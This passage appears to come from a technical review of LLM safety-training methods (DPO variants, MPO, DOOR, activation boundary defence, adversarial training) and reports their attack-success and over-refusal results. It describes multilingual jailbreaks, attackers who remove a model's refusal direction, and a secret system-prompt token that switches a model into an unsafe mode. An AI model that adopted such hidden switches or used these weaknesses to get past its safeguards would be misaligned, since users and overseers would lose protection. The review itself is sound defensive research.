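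Refusal could work in the same way. Harmful requests in Somali or Amharic are an example of the unused kind of information, since classifiers can often detect the harm inside models that go on to answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat: harmful and over-refused prompts were visibly distinct in a middle layer and overlapped more and more in later ones. (Their plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so the later layers may still separate the groups in ways that the plots don't show.)

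If the models already contain the information, a modest number of well-chosen examples might be enough to make them use it in their answers, which would fit the large effect of a few thousand harmless political prompts. However, Laubrock also found that adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the models' judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed their judgements of chat messages.

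## Can the margin be widened on purpose?

Training on a few thousand harmless political prompts raised one model's discriminability by a full unit, although nobody had designed that training around a margin. Other researchers have tried to widen the margin directly. Any gain should pass three tests. It should survive attackers who adapt to the defence, since logit pairing looked robust until someone ran a longer search. It should hold on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. It should also leave refusals of harmless prompts level, because a method can widen the gap on harmful prompts just by adding a constant to the gap on every prompt. On the published evidence, no method below clearly passes all three.

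### Losses with a target margin

Ordinary DPO sets no target for the reward margin $m$, and its push fades as $m$ grows. A target-margin loss subtracts a constant $\gamma$ first:

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses two earlier methods, ODPO and SimPO, in this form.

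ODPO keeps DPO's rewards, so the reward margin $m$ is $r_w - r_l$, and the push becomes $\sigma(\gamma - m)$. Suppose the reference model's sequence margin on a harmful prompt is −30. At $\beta = 0.1$, refusal becomes as likely as compliance when the reward margin reaches 3. DPO's push has dropped to 0.05 by that point, while ODPO's push with $\gamma = 3$ is still 0.5. But if the sequence margin starts at −60, refusal becomes as likely as compliance only at a reward margin of 6, where ODPO's push has also dropped to 0.05. A fixed target delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because the loss still measures change from the reference model.

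SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$r = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This measures where the model stands rather than how far it has moved, and it corrects for length. A 20-token refusal and a 100-token compliant answer, both with an average token probability of 0.6, have a sequence margin of +41 but equal SimPO rewards. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the refusal meets the target when its tokens are typically 1.65 times as probable as those of the compliant answer, for example 0.6 against 0.36.

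Sun and colleagues designed γ-PO to make such losses less sensitive to wrongly labelled preferences. It gives each pair of answers its own target, which is higher when the model's rewards for the two answers already differ widely and lower when they are close. Added to SimPO, it raised the average score on two tests of chat quality from 44.1 to 47.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 40.2 to 46.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also helped when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels.

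The γ-PO experiments did not test refusal, and the rule could work badly there. If a model still strongly favours complying with a harmful request, the difference in reward between refusing and complying is small or negative, so γ-PO treats the pair as doubtful and sets a low target where a safety developer would want a high one.

A test on refusal does exist for SimPO. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained chat models on 700 safety pairs, made by translating 100 English pairs into six other languages. They then measured attack success on two multilingual sets of harmful prompts:

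| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-X | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.9% | 20.9% | 11.0% | 3.7% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| SimPO | 23.0% | 13.4% | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| ORPO | 11.5% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

SimPO did worse than DPO in every column. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target margin, because SimPO, unlike DPO, also corrects for length and uses no reference model. But the result gives no reason to expect a target margin designed for chat to improve refusal.

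MPO, the method that Zhao, Hu and colleagues propose, has a target designed for safety. Let $g$ be the per-token sequence margin, that is, the refusal's average log-probability per token minus the harmful answer's. The loss for a pair is

$$\big(\beta\, g_{\text{target language}} - g_{\text{English}}\big)^2$$

where the English value comes from the model before training. Each translated pair therefore has to match the margin of its English original, and the push stays proportional to the shortfall. A second term holds the model's internal representations of English prompts in place.

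They chose this target after measuring the margin $g$ in six languages. On Llama it averaged 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and 0.04 in Bengali, where 55% did. In each of three models, ranking the languages from widest to narrowest margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest attack success. Margins are less comparable between models. In Bengali, Qwen's margin was 0.14, wider than Llama's, but 69% of attacks on Qwen succeeded. In Swahili, Qwen's average margin was 0.20, and 98% of attacks still succeeded. The margin compares two answers from a data set, and Qwen was evidently writing different ones.

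MPO also lowered attack success on prompts that mix several languages, from 18.1% to 1.6% on Llama, though each of its training pairs was in a single language. This is some evidence that its effect transfers to a new kind of prompt. Scores for chat, knowledge and mathematics fell little, if at all, but those tests are a poor measure of over-refusal. The tests used existing jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well MPO would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

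SafeDPO, another loss with a safety target, uses labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO reverses the preference in any pair where people preferred the unsafe answer, then adds a margin only when one answer is safe and the other is not. It therefore doesn't require a wide margin between two refusals, the kind of pair that reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. *BSO* calls the added margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective SafeDPO is meant to optimise.

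### Learning to refuse and unlearning harm separately

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is the wrong loss for refusal, because its push fades too early and probability can move to other answers. They therefore replace the single comparison with two separate terms:

$$-\ln \pi(y_r \mid x, y_{c,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \ln \sigma\!\left(-\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

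The first term trains the model to refuse after the opening tokens of a harmful answer, as in the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and its effect weakens as that probability falls. The researchers call the combination DOOR and add ordinary training on harmless requests to preserve general ability.

DOOR's net push on the refusal is $1 - p$, the same as in supervised fine-tuning, where $p$ is the refusal's probability. The DOOR paper describes the push as constant, but that is true of only one part of the gradient. Another part lowers the scores of all answers, including the refusal. DOOR still has an advantage over DPO, because its net push stays close to 1 while the refusal is improbable, wherever the model started.

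A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. It divides each token's probability under a DPO-trained model by its probability under the reference model, then raises the result to the power 1/5. If DPO made "cannot" 32 times as probable, that token would have a weight of 2.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. It includes representation rerouting, another group's method, which changes the model's internal states to block harmful output.

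| Training | Attack success, harmful opening in place | Attack success, automated jailbreak | Attack success, multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 40.4 |

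DOOR and W-DOOR did best when the test supplied a harmful opening, the situation they were trained on. They helped much less in multi-turn conversations, which their training data lacked. Representation rerouting showed the opposite pattern, but its developers used different training data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

The models lost little ability on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. DOOR kept the refusal rate on XSTest level, while W-DOOR raised it by three points. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suspect that some of the randomly cut "harmful" openings contain nothing harmful yet, so the model learns to start refusing after innocent words. The refusal rate is high even for the original model, and it may not measure only over-refusal, because 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe and the test may have included them. On Gemma-2-2B, over-refusal and attack success often fell together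 during longer training, which suggests that the model was getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead penalise tokens to which the base model still assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their method lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 51.0% to 0.4%, compared with 1.6% for recovery training.

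### Moving prompts apart inside the model

Other methods enlarge the feature margin. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) reports that, inside the model, harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones when they are written in languages with little training text than when they are written in English. This shortfall in separation correlates strongly with attack success. The paper's training method, SMO, uses the shortfall on each example as the training signal, much as MPO uses the shortfall in the sequence margin. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SMO cut attack success in these languages to near zero, and often to zero, and general performance was strong afterwards.

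A correlation across languages doesn't show that prompts with wider feature margins are harder to flip within one language. The fall in attack success after training is better evidence that separation matters, but training could also have lowered attack success by making the model refuse all kinds of prompts in those languages more often. Ruling that out requires testing harmless prompts in the same languages, preferably ones that look harmful.

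Methods of this kind also depend on English as a guide. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of harmful prompts had very similar representations within a language, but both were only weakly connected to the English representation of harm. Training may strengthen that connection in the languages it includes. For other languages, it might work better to align the representations directly. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that makes a prompt's vectors in different languages point the same way. *LASA* (2026) applies safety training at the part of the network where representations depend least on language. It lowered average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.7% to 2.8%.

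Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, came close to measuring a feature margin. They took harmful prompts that Vicuna-7B refuses, pushed the model's internal state in random directions, and recorded how far they could push it before refusals collapsed. Refusals dropped most sharply at a distance of about 10 to 20 in the first layer, and at larger distances in deeper layers.

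Measuring the margin with random pushes overstates it, though. The model's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions a random push of length 1 typically moves a vector only 1/64 of a unit in any one chosen direction. If the boundary were flat and 0.25 units away, a typical random push towards it would have to be 16 units long to reach it, while an attacker who knew the right direction would need a push of only 0.25 units.

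Their defence, activation boundary defence, changes no weights. While the model reads a prompt, the defence replaces each entry $x$ of the internal state, in a few chosen layers, with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta_l(x - \mu)\big) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average entry in that layer and $\alpha$ and $\beta_l$ are constants. With both constants at 1 and $\mu = 0$, an entry of 0.1 stays at 0.1 and an entry of 3 becomes 0.995. Jailbreaks tend to produce unusual internal states, and this pulls them back towards the region where the model refuses. The boundary itself stays where it was.

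Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate of over 98%, with less than 2% loss of general ability, but their detailed results are less even. On the full AdvBench set, the defence for Vicuna stopped 98 to 100% of four kinds of jailbreak, 91.5% of a fifth and 20.8% of a sixth. The average, including unattacked prompts, was 86.5%. They had tuned the defence on appended strings, and it did worst against a jailbreak that produces readable prompts. On Llama-2, which already had more safety training than Vicuna, it stopped at least 92% of every kind they tried.

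The measurements have other weaknesses. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "As an", which can also occur in a compliant answer. The tuning objective rewards successful defence and a small number of altered layers, but has no term for harmless prompts. The test of general ability uses ordinary instructions, so it could have missed a rise in refusals of harmless prompts that are close to the border. All the jailbreaks tested predate the defence, and Gao and colleagues expect it to lead to new ones.

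*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model against a stronger attacker, one who has access to its weights and can remove the internal direction that carries refusal. The method finds that direction, removes it, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats, so that refusal depends on several mechanisms. The training data also include helpful answers to ordinary and XSTest prompts, to discourage blanket refusal. The method therefore addresses both adaptation and over-refusal, but the XSTest prompts used in training can no longer serve as an independent test of over-refusal.

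### A margin between modes

One method defines a "safety alignment margin" that measures something other than the gap between refusing and complying. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary supervised loss to train Qwen3-8B to give three kinds of answer to the same prompt: a constructive safe one, an unsafe one and a refusal. A secret string in the system prompt selects the kind. The unsafe mode is meant for a company's internal testing.

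They then took the logits of the first answer token, grouped them by the kind of answer that followed, and computed a silhouette score for each answer:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is an answer's average distance to answers of the same kind, and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other kind. An answer with $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.23$ scores 0.13. The maximum is 1, and zero means the groups overlap completely. The average score was 0.131 for the co-trained model, compared with 0.033 for the original Qwen3-8B and −0.013 for a version trained with DPO.

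The difference is weak evidence of how firmly the models refuse, because the number mostly measures how strongly the secret string changes the first token. Si and colleagues measured the co-trained model across all three modes and the others only in their single normal mode. The DPO version was equally safe on their English tests, scoring 97.6 out of 100 against 97.5, and they acknowledge that a low margin doesn't imply poor safety.

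Co-training also leaves the model able to give harmful answers. With the unsafe mode switched on, 67.8% of answers were unsafe. In a related bilingual version, replacing the secret string with a random one lowered the English safety score from 97.5 to 90.8, so that version's safety depends partly on the company's control of the system prompt.

### Training on the worst nearby prompt

Adversarial training aims at the input margin. In its first form for language models, developers searched for jailbreak prompts during training and taught the model to refuse them, but searching through combinations of tokens is slow. In 2024 several groups moved the search to the vectors that represent the tokens, where a computer can follow gradients. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective. For each harmful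 prompt, the search first finds the small changes $\delta$ to the token vectors, each no longer than $\epsilon$, that make the harmful answer most probable. Training then minimises

$$-\alpha\big[\ln \pi(y_r \mid x + \delta) - \ln \pi(y_c \mid x + \delta)\big] \;-\; \ln \pi(y \mid x')$$

where $x'$ and $y$ are an ordinary request and its answer. The bracket is the sequence margin on the altered prompt. So this training widens a margin where the search found it to be narrow, which is much closer to enlarging the input margin than raising the gap on the original prompt would be.

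The altered vectors usually don't correspond to any text that anyone could type, so it isn't obvious why training on them should stop real jailbreaks. Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters the last few examples. The limit falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows, even though the attacker changes the inputs and the training changes only their vectors.

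The limit also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix, which turns inputs into vectors, stretches different directions. Suppose it stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks another to a tenth. A training radius of 1 then covers input changes of up to 0.1 in the first direction and up to 10 in the second. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on uneven stretching. In experiments with six language models and six kinds of jailbreak, the modified method balanced resistance and general ability better than the original. The theorem applies only to the simplified model and gives no guarantee for real ones.

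Because the search runs again at every training step, the model trains against attacks adapted to its current weights, more thoroughly than with any other family of methods here. However, the search covers only changes within $\epsilon$ and is limited to the number of steps the developer has the compute to run, so evaluation needs a stronger search than training used.

Evidence on unfamiliar attacks is moderately encouraging. Fu and Wang note that training on altered vectors has helped against jailbreaks that change individual tokens and also against ones that rewrite the whole prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result that training on appended strings of one length can protect against strings whose length grows with its square. The same paper proposes giving more weight to the altered prompts that the model handles worst. MixAT, a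 2025 method, adds some real jailbreak prompts to the altered vectors. (Cheng and colleagues' training on partly hidden prompts pursues a similar aim, with distance counted in tokens.)

This training inherently risks over-refusal, as certificates do. If the vectors for "neighbour's" and "own" are 0.4 apart and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, then training the model to refuse everything within $\epsilon$ of a question about breaking into a neighbour's car also trains it to refuse the same question about the user's own car. The term for ordinary requests counteracts this only if the data include harmless requests this close to harmful ones. The pairs of harmful and harmless political prompts would be a natural addition.

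Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal states instead of the token vectors. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation this takes by training a small set of adjustments to the internal states instead of all the weights. The adjustments worked best when they covered a stretch of tokens at the end of the text and avoided the last layers. *MULBERE*, by Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, applies latent adversarial training to Llama-2-7B-Chat in languages with plentiful, moderate and scarce training text, alternating it with training on ordinary chat examples.

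### Widening the margin on harmless prompts

Most of these methods target harmful prompts and try to preserve the model's behavior on harmless ones. But harmless prompts also have a signed margin, which developers can train directly.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. A reward model scores the written reasoning and final answer together for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts, the reward prioritises safety. On harmless prompts, it includes the minimum of the scores, so a high safety score can't make up for an unhelpful answer. For example, a needless refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.9 for honesty would average 0.67, but its minimum is 0.1. A penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, but only on harmless prompts. These differences push the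 two groups in opposite directions, as a rise in discriminability requires. Someone must first label every training prompt as harmful or harmless, which is hardest for prompts near the border.

Chen, Hao and colleagues average the sequence margin over wrongly refused harmless prompts that they kept out of training, so a lower value is better. They compare ordinary supervised training with a version that adds one step, refusal-orthogonal projection, while keeping the data, layers and settings the same. Any further fall in the average therefore comes from the added step, not the helpful examples. Few of the other methods have such a clean control. A developer could run the same measurement on harmful prompts to check that their margins had not fallen too.
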